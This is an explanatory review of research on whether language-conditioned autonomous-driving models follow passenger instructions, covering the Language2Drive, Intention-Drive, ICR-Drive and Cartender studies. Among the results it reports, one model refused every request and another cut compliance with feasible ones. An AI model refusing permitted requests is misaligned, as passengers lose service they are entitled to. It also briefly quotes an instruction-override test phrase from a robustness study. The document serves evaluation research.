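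The recordings contain no passenger requests, so Zheng and colleagues had a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, write them in two steps. The model first used the video and the vehicle's recorded motion to label what the car was doing, choosing from a fixed list of manoeuvres such as "Turn Left" or "Stop" and adding whether the car was speeding up, slowing down or keeping its speed. It then used these labels and the scene to write what a passenger might have said, such as a request to park next to the building on the right side of the road. A vision-language model also checked that the requests matched the labels, and human annotators corrected the cases it flagged.

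The main measure is the Intent Success Rate (ISR), the share of scenes in which a planned trajectory meets two conditions:

ISR = (number of scenes where the trajectory is both safe and faithful) / (number of scenes)

A trajectory is "safe" if it is free of collisions and physically possible for a car. It is "faithful" if it satisfies the request, which another automated check by a vision-language model decides. A car should therefore score 0 for a scene if it stops smoothly at the café when its passenger asked for the north entrance, or if it hits a cyclist on the way to the correct entrance.

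Zheng and colleagues tested one system, InternVL3.0-2B, a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters that they trained further on their own scenes. Its average displacement error was 1.35 metres and it collided in 2.1% of scenes, but its Intent Success Rate was only 35.6%. In more than 62% of scenes, the model planned a trajectory that hit nothing but still failed, either because the judge found that it did not fulfil the request or because no car could have driven it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low success rate to poor understanding of intent.

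### How much the 35.6% can bear

The result supports their general point that a plan can be close to the recorded drive, avoid every obstacle and still miss what the passenger asked for. It is much weaker evidence about how well driving models in general follow requests. The results table has only one row, despite the "spectrum of baseline models" promised in the abstract. The model is small and was trained lightly, with one pass through the scenes in batches of four, or about 340 updates if each scene counted once. It also had only the front camera's view, so it could not have found a building already beside the car. A larger model with more cameras might do far better.

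A more basic problem is that whoever wrote the instructions had seen what the driver did, so each request describes the recorded drive. If the car in the video turned left, the request involved turning left. A model that ignored the text and predicted what a human driver would do next would therefore satisfy many requests. This makes it impossible to tell how much of the 35.6% success rate came from following the instructions.

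NAVSIM has a control that shows how much sensors contribute to a model's score. Dauner and colleagues included two drivers that receive no camera images. One holds its speed and heading and scores 20.6. The other uses the car's motion and the navigation command and scores 65.6, against 84.0 for the best models with sensors. The corresponding control for Intention-Drive would be the same model without its instructions, but Zheng and colleagues report no such test. A stricter approach is to keep the scene and change the request, as the later benchmark Language2Drive does. The match between instruction and recording also gives a model little reason to read the text during training.

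The automated judge could also make the success rate look too low. Zheng and colleagues do not name the model they used or report how often it agrees with people. If it wrongly rejected two in five good trajectories and never accepted a bad one, a true success rate of 59% would be measured as 35.6%. They could have estimated how often it wrongly rejects trajectories by having it score the human drivers' own, which should nearly always satisfy requests written to describe them. This check is especially important because the model's plans were on average only 1.35 metres from drives that presumably did what the passenger asked, yet the judge failed almost two-thirds of the plans. The average may hide some very large errors, and a metre or two can separate the right lane from the wrong one, but an overly strict judge would produce the same pattern.

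The Intent Success Rate's safety condition also omits speed limits and oncoming traffic, both of which nuPlan checks. A car that rightly refuses to stop on a blind bend counts as a failure, because it can succeed only by doing what the passenger asked. Real passengers will make requests that a car should refuse, though such requests will be rare among those written to fit ordinary recorded drives.

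### The case for the standard scores

Defenders of the standard scores can fairly reply that safety has to come first. A trajectory that hits a cyclist is bad whatever the passenger wanted, which is why NAVSIM and nuPlan multiply the rest of the score by a collision penalty that no amount of comfort or progress can offset. Dauner and colleagues describe avoiding collisions and staying on the road as "imperative".

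Safety is also much easier to measure. Software can compute whether two vehicles touched from their positions and outlines, without interpreting anyone's words. NAVSIM gives identical results when researchers repeat a test with the same plans, which matters in a competition that drew 463 entries from 143 teams. If a language model judged the entries, updating the model could change a team's rank.

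There is also evidence that NAVSIM's PDM Score predicts performance outside its own test. Dauner and colleagues ran 151 planners through nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. For all five types of planner, the PDM Score predicted the closed-loop result better than a score based on distance from the human trajectory. This makes it a better guide to safe driving, but like the PDM Score, the closed-loop score leaves out what the user wants.

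Finally, the benchmark designers could score only what the recordings contained. The drivers who collected nuPlan's data followed known routes between set points and were told to drive naturally and safely. Nobody recorded what a passenger wanted, so Zheng and colleagues had to invent the passengers' goals.

These are good reasons to keep collisions and road limits as strict conditions, but the Intent Success Rate also has a safety condition. These reasons do less to justify the rest of the standard formulas. The weight on progress already reflects a guess about what users want, and Dauner and colleagues designed NAVSIM's score so that others could add terms or change the weights. The standard scores are also incomplete on safety, and Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that NAVSIM's score ignores red lights and stop signs.

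Some passenger requests can be scored more objectively than others. If a passenger has marked the north entrance on the map, software can check whether the car stopped within three metres of it as reliably as it can check for a collision. "Find somewhere I can get my suitcase out" is harder to score because a judge has to decide how much room is enough, and sensible people might disagree.

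## Giving a car opposite instructions in the same scene

Zheng and colleagues could not tell how much of their model's success came from the passenger's words, because each request described what the recorded driver had done anyway. A counterfactual instruction test avoids this problem by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on vision-language-action models, mostly by letting the models drive in simulation. Its headline finding is that when a car did what it was asked, it failed the opposite request in the same scene 93.2% of the time. The figure is correct, but it is high in large part because the cars rarely fulfilled any request. Less prominent results in the paper are better evidence that many models hardly react to a passenger's instructions.

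### Why one obeyed request proves little

A car that turns left at every crossroads, whatever its passenger says, would seem to follow instructions to someone who tested it only with "turn left". Telling it to "go straight" would reveal the problem, because it would still turn left.

You and colleagues therefore run each scene twice. Both runs start with the same map, traffic, sensor history and random seed, and only the instruction differs. Each instruction is feasible, and a car that fulfils one cannot also fulfil the other. Let a be 1 if the car fulfils the first request and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the second. The two main scores are then averages over all pairs:

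individual success = 100 × average of (a + b) / 2

paired success = 100 × average of (a × b)

In a left-or-straight pair, the car that always turns left fulfills the left request (a = 1) but not the straight one (b = 0). Its individual success is 100 × (1 + 0) / 2 = 50, and its paired success is 100 × (1 × 0) = 0. The gap between the two scores is always half the percentage of pairs in which the car fulfilled exactly one request, so the gap of 50 here means it did so in every pair.

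A car that ignores its passenger can still complete some pairs by chance. If it chose between turning left and going straight by coin toss, it would follow each instruction half the time and complete a quarter of the pairs. Using the same random seed for both runs should make it choose the same way in each, but You and colleagues concede that a shared seed does not guarantee identical random draws. A few completed pairs are therefore weak evidence that a car follows instructions.

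### Four kinds of request

The main test has 64 pairs in the CARLA simulator, 16 for each of four kinds of request.

| What the request controls | First request | Opposite request |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Turn left at a junction | Go straight on |
| A lasting behaviour | Pass a slow truck | Stay behind it |
| A place in the scene | Park in space B204 | Park in space B205 |
| A plan with several steps | Visit space B208, then F206 | Visit F206, then B208 |

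Each request comes in three wordings with the same meaning, so every model makes 64 × 2 × 3 = 384 runs, which form 192 pairs. Software judges each run from the car's position, speed and timing, without comparing it to a recorded drive. To succeed at parking in B204, for example, the car normally has to be inside the bay, within 15 degrees of the right heading and almost stationary for three seconds. If the request is to hold a certain speed along a stretch of road, the car has to drive the whole stretch, so it can't pass by stopping beforehand. The car also fails if it crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light.

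Another 30 pairs take place in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that lets a model drive through reconstructions of real recorded scenes. Each request has only one wording, so every model makes 60 runs.

### 118 successes and four completed pairs

The table gives the CARLA results for the six main models. Relaxed paired success also accepts some near misses. The last column measures progress on 24 ordinary routes without passenger requests, from 0 to 1, with a deduction for slowness.

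| Model | Learned to drive in CARLA | Requests fulfilled (of 384) | Pairs completed (of 192) | Relaxed paired success | Progress on ordinary routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | Yes | 47 (12.24%) | 0 | 18.23% | 0.27 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | No | 31 (8.07%) | 2 (1.04%) | 30.73% | 0.30 |
| SimLingo | Yes | 30 (7.81%) | 2 (1.04%) | 35.94% | 0.77 |
| Qwen-Drive | No | 7 (1.82%) | 0 | 3.12% | 0.01 |
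| OneVL | No | 2 (0.52%) | 0 | 3.65% | 0.05 |
| Impromptu VLA | No | 1 (0.26%) | 0 | 6.25% | 0.02 |

Together the six models fulfilled 118 requests in 2,304 runs. They fulfilled both requests in four pairs, which account for eight of those successes. The other 110 (93.2%) had no successful counterpart.

However, a model that responded to every instruction but drove badly could produce nearly the same figure. Suppose it fulfils 8% of requests, and success at one request has no bearing on success at the opposite one. After any success, it has an 8% chance of fulfilling the opposite request, so 92% of its successes will be one-sided. Applying this calculation to each of the six models gives about five completed pairs and about 91% of successes one-sided, close to the observed 93.2%.

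LMDrive fulfilled the most requests but completed no pairs. This is weaker evidence of fixed habits than it seems, because its 47 successes come from only 17 distinct requests, 14 of which it fulfilled in all three wordings. If those 17 were scattered at random across the 64 pairs, there would be about a 30% chance that no two fell in the same pair.

The models can sometimes carry out both instructions in a pair. At one junction, SimLingo turned left in one run and went straight in the other, as instructed. In another scene, Alpamayo 1.5 passed a slow vehicle in one run and stayed behind it in the other. But when told to stay behind a slow truck in a different scene, it overtook the truck and described itself as completing the pass.

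### Safe drives that barely change

In the reconstructed real scenes, good driving and poor instruction-following are easier to tell apart. Safety is the percentage of runs in which the car neither collided nor left the road. The driving score measures how far the car got along a reference path for the request. The last column gives the typical distance between the two drives in a pair, averaged over time.

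| Model | Individual success | Paired success | Safety | Driving score | Distance between paired drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 13.33 | 0 | 93.33 | 97.10 | 0.23 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11.67 | 0 | 100 | 97.17 | 0.15 m |
| SimLingo | 6.67 | 3.33 | 68.33 | 83.09 | 2.61 m |
| AutoVLA | 1.67 | 0 | 41.67 | 76.94 | 2.25 m |
| Qwen-Drive | 0 | 0 | 43.33 | 69.16 | 0.31 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 0 | 0 | 30.00 | 68.85 | 3.07 m |
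| OneVL | 0 | 0 | 43.33 | 43.82 | 0.36 m |
| ReCogDrive | 0 | 0 | 33.33 | 43.57 | 0.10 m |

Alpamayo 1.5 drove without a collision and scored 97.17 for driving, but completed no pairs. The driving score barely depends on the request because it accepts any position within 5 metres of the reference path, usually enough to include the next lane. In one pair, the passenger asked the car to keep its lane in one run and to move one lane to the left in the other. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100 for driving both times, although it never made the lane change.

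The zero for paired success is less damning than it looks, because many human drivers would fail too. Of the 30 pairs, 21 concern speed, and some of the required ranges are very narrow. One pair requires 19.25 to 20.75 km/h in one run and 21.25 to 22.75 km/h in the other. In most scenes, the car has 5.3 seconds to comply after the instruction.

The distance between the two drives is more informative, because a car that followed instructions imprecisely would still speed up when asked to go faster. Alpamayo 1.5's two drives were only 15 centimetres apart, and in the speed pairs its average speed typically changed by 0.21 km/h. It drove almost the same way whatever the passenger asked for. SimLingo's speed changed by 3.51 km/h, and it completed the only pair that any of the eight models managed, by driving at 3 to 7 km/h and then at 8 to 12 km/h. But a large distance does not prove obedience;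 Impromptu VLA's drives were the furthest apart, and it fulfilled no requests.

The way You and colleagues connected each model may explain some of the weak response. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* says that Alpamayo 1.5 can be steered with text commands such as "turn left in 200m", which are more formulaic than what most passengers would say. NVIDIA's settings for running Alpamayo 2 Super in AlpaSim also include an optional guidance mode for navigation text, which needs two large graphics processors. The researchers don't report whether they switched it on.

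### Opposite requests, nearly identical plans

The strongest evidence that instructions barely affect the models' plans comes from open-loop tests, where the simulator's controls play no part. You et al. took 441 pairs of requests from recorded Waymo drives. Each request has a reference trajectory, and the two trajectories in a pair are 3.962 metres apart on average. When four models planned a trajectory for each request, their paired plans differed by only 0.178 to 0.355 metres on average, which is 4% to 9% of the distance between the reference trajectories.

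For 241 of these pairs, the researchers also checked whether each plan did what the passenger asked. The requests were simple, such as stopping or driving on. One model, DriveMA-2B, fulfilled 38.38% of the requests but fulfilled both requests in only three pairs (1.24%). If its success on one request were independent of its success on the other, it would have fulfilled both in about 35 pairs (15%). The other three models each fulfilled about 35% of requests but never both in a pair.

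An always-left car would produce the same pattern. Chance alone would have given each of the four models roughly 30 completed pairs, but together they completed only three. Differences in difficulty between scenes can't explain the shortfall, since a model would tend to succeed at both requests in an easy scene. Most likely, each model planned one default behaviour for the scene, which happened to match one of the two requests. In CARLA, chance would have given only about five completed pairs across all six models, too few to reveal much of a shortfall.

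### Unable to drive, or indifferent to words?

The low scores in CARLA are harder to interpret because relaxing the criteria raises SimLingo's paired success from 1.04% to 35.94% and Alpamayo 1.5's to 30.73%. Depending on the task, the relaxed criteria may accept a car that reaches a wider area around its target, points up to 45 degrees away from the right heading, or never stops in the parking space. This suggests that the models often did only part of what the passenger asked.

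But the relaxed score also drops the rule that a car must fail the opposite request. If the enlarged target areas for two neighbouring parking spaces overlap, a car that ignored its passenger could satisfy both requests by driving to the same spot twice. SimLingo's relaxed score of 35.94% therefore does not establish that it follows a third of opposite requests. Relaxed scores are also much lower in the reconstructed scenes, where no model gets above 6.67%.

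Some of the models could barely drive in CARLA. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* lists the company's own recordings and public driving data among the training material, so the simulator's rendered streets were probably unfamiliar to the model. Qwen-Drive, OneVL and Impromptu VLA were also trained on real recordings, and all three scored 0.05 or less for progress on the ordinary routes. Their failure to park in a named space is almost no evidence of whether they understood the name.

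The multi-step requests have a similar problem. No model succeeded in any of the 504 runs that involved visiting places in order, choosing a fallback or returning to a remembered place. In one remembered-place pair, Alpamayo 1.5 travelled less than 14 metres in each run and stood still for about 95% of the time. In the run that the researchers inspected, it stopped after hitting an obstacle, so it may have failed despite understanding the whole plan.

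It is also uncertain whether every CARLA task was achievable. You et al. state that a program with access to the hidden targets completed both requests in every pair. They document all 180 of these runs for the reconstructed scenes, but for CARLA their appendix describes live checks on 47 selected cases.

LMDrive's failures are harder to attribute to inability, because the model was designed to follow instructions in ordinary language and was released with about 64,000 clips of instructed driving (Shao, 2024). *Cartender* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later tested released models under conditions closer to those LMDrive was built for. It gave them two feasible instructions for the same scene and checked their predicted trajectories. LMDrive fulfilled both instructions in 3.20% of pairs, Qwen-Drive in 21.13% and SimLingo in 50.00%. The test is not fully independent, since two of its authors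 also worked on Language2Drive. The models were also tested on different data, so the figures shouldn't be read as a ranking.

When the researchers removed the instruction altogether, SimLingo's planned trajectory moved by 2.511 metres, LMDrive's by 0.178 and Qwen-Drive's by 0.064. SimLingo clearly uses its instructions, so its 1.04% in Language2Drive probably reflects harder tasks and imperfect driving more than ignoring instructions. LMDrive and Qwen-Drive seem to plan mostly from the scene.

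Even so, Qwen-Drive responds well to an instruction in a different form. In *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) froze real recordings shortly before a junction and asked for legal manoeuvres that the driver had not chosen. When Qwen-Drive received a sentence together with a navigation command, it planned the requested manoeuvre 78% of the time from 15 metres away and 89% from 5 metres. With the sentence alone, the figures fell to 43% and 34%. Alpamayo 1.5 planned the requested manoeuvre 31% and 27% of the time, only two percentage points more than with no instruction, although it received input from one camera instead of several.

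Language2Drive withholds navigation commands that would reveal the correct maneuver, so it measures how a model responds to words. A carmaker could get better results for simple turns by having other software translate "turn left" into a navigation command, but that would not help a passenger who wants a particular parking space.

### The same request in other words

Passengers shouldn't have to guess which wording works. In CARLA, no model completed a pair of opposite instructions in all three wordings. Alpamayo 1.5 fulfilled 16 distinct requests in at least one wording, but failed 12 of them in another. SimLingo fulfilled 15 in at least one wording and failed 9 of those in another, while LMDrive fulfilled 17 and failed 3.

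These differences may have causes other than language. In one scene, SimLingo succeeded with "Turn left at this intersection" but failed on safety with two other wordings. It met the relaxed criteria for the left turn all three times, so it may have interpreted every wording correctly. You et al. ran each wording with only one random seed, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the differences.

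Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, studied wording more directly. They ran LMDrive and a similar model, BEVDriver, on fixed CARLA routes and rewrote the navigation instructions in four ways. The table shows how many points each change added to or subtracted from the driving score, which is the same kind of score Bench2Drive uses.

| Change to "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" | LMDrive, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, short routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
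|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original score* | 70.40 | 35.63 | 70.20 | 48.90 |
| Paraphrase: "Just up ahead, take a left" | −14.94 | +5.11 | −8.98 | −5.59 |
| Missing detail: "Make a turn up ahead" | −15.18 | −7.10 | −9.76 | −17.65 |
| Typing errors or capitals | −14.37 | +9.44 | −0.53 | −6.12 |
| Contradiction: "Ignore the navigation and turn right" | −33.64 | −4.40 | −32.50 | −14.25 |

A harmless paraphrase lowered LMDrive's score by almost 15 points on short routes but raised it by five on full routes. Typing errors raised the full-route score by more than nine points, and it is hard to see why misspelled instructions would improve driving. Hamid and colleagues conclude that the model is unstable when the wording changes. Chance may also contribute to these differences, even though they kept the route and random seed fixed.

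Contradictory instructions lowered both models' scores by over 32 points on short routes, far more than the other changes did, so these cars do react to language. This qualifies the evidence that LMDrive plans mostly from the scene. Differences that look small in a single planned trajectory might add up over a route, or matter most at junctions.

ICR-Drive still can't establish that the cars obey, because it scores every run against the original route. A car that turns right when told to loses points, and so does one that gets confused and stops. Language2Drive would count that right turn as a success if it met the other criteria. The two tests also treat the speaker differently. Hamid and colleagues regard "turn right instead" as an attempt to override the navigation, but a passenger who had changed her mind could say the same thing. To decide whether to obey, a car also has to know who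 is speaking and whether that person may change the route.

### When the request is dangerous

A car can safely fulfil both requests in every pair in Language2Drive's main test. You et al. added six cases in which it should not do what the passenger says. Two requests are to park in an occupied space. The others are to overtake when it is unsafe, follow another car less than a second behind, drive at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) or more despite a lower limit, and cut in dangerously. The right response is to refuse in two of the six cases, use a safe fallback in two, and carry out a restricted version of the request in two.

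The six main models gave three fully correct responses in 36 trials, and all three were refusals. None of the 24 trials that called for a fallback or a restricted version succeeded. LMDrive did best, with two correct refusals and safe driving in five of six cases. Alpamayo 1.5 carried out the dangerous request in two cases, and Impromptu VLA did so in one. SimLingo never did, but it still failed the safety check in all six cases.

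Refusing is easier than offering an alternative because it mainly requires a car not to do something. The cars in this test couldn't reply in words, so software judged refusals from their driving, and a car might pass without understanding the danger. Qwen-Drive, which had made almost no progress on the ordinary routes, made one of the three correct refusals. To offer an alternative, a car has to work out what the passenger wanted, find a safe way to provide at least some of it, and drive there. If a passenger says "pull over here" on a blind bend, the car can refuse by driving on, but this takes her further from where she wanted to get out.

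These results are preliminary because the test has only six cases and each model ran each case once. The test also lacks harmless requests for comparison, so it would not detect a car that refuses everything, as one model did in Afroze and colleagues' study.

Cartender, a model by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, estimates whether the scene permits the requested manoeuvre and gives the instruction less influence when it probably doesn't. On recorded scenes, this cut the share of infeasible requests that the model carried out from 53.36% to 14.18%. But in a related test, the share of feasible requests it fulfilled also fell, from 61.6% to 43.8%. The model doesn't explicitly refuse requests, so a passenger whose reasonable request had no effect would not know whether the model had rated it infeasible or had simply failed to respond.

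## Why training on recorded drives teaches models to ignore instructions

A recorded drive shows what one driver did at one moment. If she turned left at a junction where she could also have gone straight on, nobody can recreate the same traffic to film the other choice. To train a vision-language-action model on the recording, researchers attach an instruction, often by describing what she did. The data then pairs this scene with "turn left" and a left turn, but not with "go straight on" and a drive straight ahead. Chen and colleagues, who built Cartender to deal with this problem, point out that more recordings can't supply the missing outcome, because each new scene also happens only once.

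### When the scene gives the answer away

Training reduces the distance between the planned trajectory and the recorded one. The model can use any clue that predicts the recorded trajectory, and the instruction is only one of them. If the car is slowing down beside the centre line, its speed and position already suggest a left turn. *SimLingo* pointed out that when researchers write the instructions after the drive, a model that can infer the action from the image does not need to process the words.

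Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, a study of robots, use conditional mutual information to express the idea:

I(a; ℓ | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | ℓ, o)

Here a is the action, ℓ the instruction and o the observation, meaning what the robot senses. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula is the uncertainty about the action given the observation, minus the uncertainty given both the observation and the instruction. If the observation determines the action, both terms are 0, and a model can ignore the instruction and still predict the action equally well.

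Even an instruction given well before a turn helps a model predict the driver's trajectory for only a short part of the approach. Suppose the model plans three seconds ahead, and the driver hears "turn left" 20 seconds before the turn. At first, her next three seconds look the same whether or not she is going to turn. Once she starts to brake, the car's motion begins to reveal her plan. The instruction is most useful for about three seconds before she brakes, when the trajectory the model has to predict includes her braking but the motion so far does not. It may stay useful a little longer, because braking doesn't distinguish left from right, but the model can predict most of the approach without it.

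### Four junctions and three policies

A toy dataset shows why training error can't reveal whether a model follows instructions. It has four recordings.

| Junction | What the model can see | Instruction | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slowing near the centre line; left and straight on are open | "Turn left" | Turned left |
| 2 | Holding speed; left and straight on are open | "Go straight on" | Went straight on |
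| 3 | Slowing near the kerb; right and straight on are open | "Turn right" | Turned right |
| 4 | Holding speed; no-entry sign on the left | "Go straight on" | Went straight on |

Three policies reproduce every recorded manoeuvre and behave differently only on new requests. A scene-only policy ignores the instruction, turning towards the side on which the car is slowing and otherwise driving straight on. A words-only policy follows the instruction and ignores the signs. A combined policy follows the instruction if the signs allow it and otherwise drives straight on.

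| Policy | Training errors | "Turn left" at junction 2 | "Turn left" at junction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene-only | 0 of 4 | Goes straight on, ignoring the passenger | Goes straight on |
| Words-only | 0 of 4 | Turns left | Turns into the no-entry road |
| Combined | 0 of 4 | Turns left | Goes straight on |

Now suppose another driver approaches junction 2 in the same way, hears "turn left" and turns left. The scene-only policy has to get one of the two recordings wrong, so training now penalizes it. The words-only policy still makes no errors. Correcting it requires data with an instruction that the scene rules out, such as "turn left" at junction 4, labeled as impossible.

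Real datasets contain similar junctions where drivers went different ways, so ignoring the instruction usually increases training error, but the increase may be small. If 95 of 100 drivers go straight on after the same kind of approach, a policy that always goes straight on is wrong only five times.

### Ignored commands and ignored cameras

Researchers noticed this problem before driving models could take sentences as input. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), Codevilla, Müller and colleagues trained networks to drive with commands such as "left" and "straight". They noted that a network that receives the command as one more input "is not forced to take the commands into account", so they built a separate output branch for each command and used the command to select the branch. On a one-fifth-scale truck, this cut the share of missed turns from 11.1% to zero.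 *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) describes the same weakness in networks that take in the command alongside the images. Separate branches work for a short list of commands, but nobody can build one for every sentence a passenger might say.

Models can neglect their cameras for the same reason. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight. They trained a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command. Its average error was 0.35 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, a model that also used cameras. Replacing VAD's images with blank ones raised its error only to 0.46 metres, while halving its speed reading raised it to 3.19 metres. The small network's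 plans hit the kerb more often than VAD's, so the cameras did help, but the usual error score hardly rewarded using them. A model that can score well without its cameras can presumably also score well without using a written instruction.

In *Latent-Centroid Steering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem partly to the training objective. They argue that a model trained to minimise its distance from recorded trajectories drifts towards the typical trajectory for each scene, so it plans almost the same trajectory with or without a command. They call this "conditional policy collapse". The objective can't be the whole cause, because the typical trajectory for a given scene and command still depends on the command wherever different commands led to different drives. A model would collapse only if the command rarely added information beyond what the scene provided, or if the network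 failed to learn to use that information.

### Does redundancy cause the neglect?

You et al., whose models planned nearly the same drive for opposite requests, consider this explanation plausible but say that confirming it takes controlled training comparisons. Yang, Chen and Chen (2026) came close to such a comparison in *NudgeVAD*. They froze a VAD planner, which uses a left, right or straight command to choose among three trajectories, and added a component that reads a sentence and corrects the chosen trajectory. With reliable commands, the sentences reduced the average error over six seconds by only 3 millimetres, from 2.729 to 2.726 metres. When the researchers used random commands in both training and testing, the model with sentences had an error of 2.806 metres, compared with 3.118 for a planner trained for the same time without language.

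The sentences and recordings were the same in both cases, so the model had learned to use language when no other input contained the answer. This is good evidence that redundancy matters, although the experiment varied the command rather than the clues in the scene. Another limitation is that it measured error, and the researchers found that lower error doesn't always mean better compliance.

Robots provide a closer parallel. Glossop and colleagues tested a robot arm on tasks such as putting a mushroom in a pot. When the objects on the table left only one sensible task, ordinary training worked about as well as training with alternative instructions for the same scene. When other objects made several tasks possible, the ordinary model often wavered between them, and the model trained with alternative instructions succeeded about twice as often. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that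 changing the instruction alters robot policies' internal predictions, often without changing their actions. When asked for a different visible object, the robots mostly picked up the one they associated with the scene.

### Instructions spoken before the turn

Someone who writes an instruction after watching a recorded drive already knows how it ended, while a passenger speaks before the turn. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer studied this difference and note that an instruction written afterwards can't have influenced the driver, though a model may still learn to follow instructions from such examples. When an instruction is spoken beforehand, the time it was given is also known, so a model can learn when it applies.

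A system built to synchronise speech, camera video and satellite positioning recorded 60 drives guided by Google Maps and 28 guided by a passenger while the app ran silently. The app and the passenger announced the same 87 manoeuvres, but in very different words.

| Instructions for the same 87 manoeuvres | Passenger | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Name a road | 1.1% | 93.1% |
| Give a distance | 0% | 34.5% |
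| Mention a fixed object, such as a stop sign | 52.9% | 67.8% |
| Use words like "here" or "now" | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Median time from first instruction to end of manoeuvre | 22.8 s | 24.7 s |

A model can't interpret "right here" without knowing where the car was when the passenger spoke. App recordings are cheap to collect but contain almost no such phrases, so Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tested whether models trained on the app's prompts can follow a passenger.

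They fine-tuned (further trained) four released models on the Google Maps drives and tested them on the passenger drives. Fine-tuning cut the average error over three seconds by 23% to 59%. Alpamayo 1.5 predicted 30% of left turns and 6% of right turns before fine-tuning, and 83% of each after. But results with the instruction removed suggest that these gains don't come from better instruction-following.

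The first two columns of figures below compare the fine-tuned models' errors with and without the passenger's words. The last two come from the junction test, in which the instructions were for legal manoeuvres that the driver had not made. They show how much more often, in percentage points, a model planned the requested manoeuvre with the instruction than without it, before and after fine-tuning. Qwen-Drive's gains are for instructions given as a sentence alone.

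| Model | Error with instruction | Error without it | Gain at 15 m, before → after | Gain at 5 m, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.775 m | 0.772 m | +2 → +4 | +2 → +3 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 0.693 m | 0.686 m | +8 → +31 | +2 → +18 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.609 m | 0.661 m | +19 → +17 | +21 → +22 |
| Impromptu VLA | 0.554 m | 0.579 m | 0 → 0 | 0 → −1 |

Removing the instruction made no clear difference to either Alpamayo model, and raised the error by about 5 centimetres for Qwen-Drive and 2.5 for Impromptu VLA. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on having the instruction at test time. The models had probably learned more about the roads, the camera and how the car moved.

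Alpamayo 1.5 had the largest drop in error, 59%, but its success with the alternative manoeuvres fell from 31% to 24% at 15 metres and from 27% to 13% at 5 metres. Its response to instructions had hardly changed, but it had become better at predicting what the driver was about to do, and in this test the correct manoeuvre was always a different one.

A passenger's instruction normally agrees with what the driver is about to do, so a model that can use the instruction may not need it. Removing the instruction is therefore not a sufficient test of whether a model can use it. Alpamayo 2 Super's error stayed the same without the passenger's words, but the model gained 31 points when the words asked for something other than what the driver did.

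This ability weakened as the car got closer to the junction. At the stop line, the fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super planned only 4% of the alternative manoeuvres. Making the car appear parked, by repeating one image and setting its recent motion to zero, raised the figure to 34%. Recent motion may have overridden the instructions, but the images changed too, so they could also explain the rise. The same change lowered the figure for Qwen-Drive without fine-tuning from 93% to 21%.

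The form of the instruction also mattered, since Qwen-Drive did much better on the approach when a navigation command accompanied the sentence. Glossop and colleagues suggest a likely reason in explaining why their own method uses simple commands. A command such as "turn left" corresponds closely to one action in every scene, so a model is less likely to ignore it than a sentence about a road name or a stop sign, which is less directly linked to steering.

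The passenger recordings come from one person in one city, and the junction tests are open-loop, so no car had to complete the turn it planned. Four people have written labels for the same videos, but Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have not finished the comparisons, so it is not yet clear whether instructions spoken beforehand train models better than labels written afterward. They also plan to train a model on the same drives without instructions, to measure how much the language contributed.

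Even if spoken instructions turn out to be better, they solve only part of the problem, because a driver who hears "turn left" still makes only the left turn. For the drives in the junction tests, the researchers chose legal turns at random, across 321 approaches to 117 junctions. Training on drives like these would probably help more, since the location would no longer predict the turn.

### Adding the drives that never happened

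In a simulator, researchers can restart a scene and change what happens next. SimLingo computed several possible futures from saved simulator states, paired each with its own instruction, and trained a model on the pairs. The model followed 73% of test instructions, compared with roughly a quarter for a version trained only on the simulator's standard commands.

A real drive cannot be restarted from the same moment with a different instruction. *Vega*, a driving model, comes with a dataset of about 100,000 scenes with varied instructions and matching trajectories (*Vega*, 2026). Such a dataset widens a model's vocabulary, but the model needs the instructions to predict the trajectory only if similar scenes appear with different instructions and trajectories.

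Chen and colleagues built such alternatives from recorded Waymo drives. At selected moments, a vision-language model proposes other things the driver could have done, with an instruction for each. Software turns the proposals into trajectories that start from the car's real position and speed, then rejects those that conflict with their instruction or exceed physical or comfort limits. Instructions that the scene can't support become negative examples, which need a label but no trajectory. In the toy dataset, the new trajectories would penalise the scene-only policy, and the negative examples would let training correct the words-only policy.

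The method produced 3,603 feasible instructions for 2,487 scenes, with four trajectories per instruction. Of these 14,412 trajectories, 8,974 (62%) passed the checks. On the Rater Feedback Score, an automated measure of driving quality, they averaged 8.203, while the real drives they branched from averaged 7.906. Two-thirds of them scored higher than the corresponding real drive, and the best of the four for each instruction averaged 8.642. But the score doesn't measure whether a trajectory fulfils its instruction, and neither the score nor the checks guarantee that it avoids a collision.

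Some of the negative examples may also be mislabeled. Two reviewers examined 228 instructions that the method had marked as infeasible and confirmed 202 of them (88.6%). If some of the other 26 were feasible, the model was learning to ignore reasonable requests.

Cartender, the model they trained on this data, estimates how well the scene supports an instruction and expresses this as a number g between 0 and 1. At each step in generating a trajectory, it computes

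v = v₀ + g (vₗ − v₀)

where v₀ is the adjustment it would make without an instruction and vₗ the adjustment with one. When g is 0 the words have no effect on generation, and when g is 1 they have their full effect. Cartender generates 24 candidate trajectories this way and ranks those that meet its physical and comfort limits. Chen and colleagues trained the ranking with a reward for matching the instruction.

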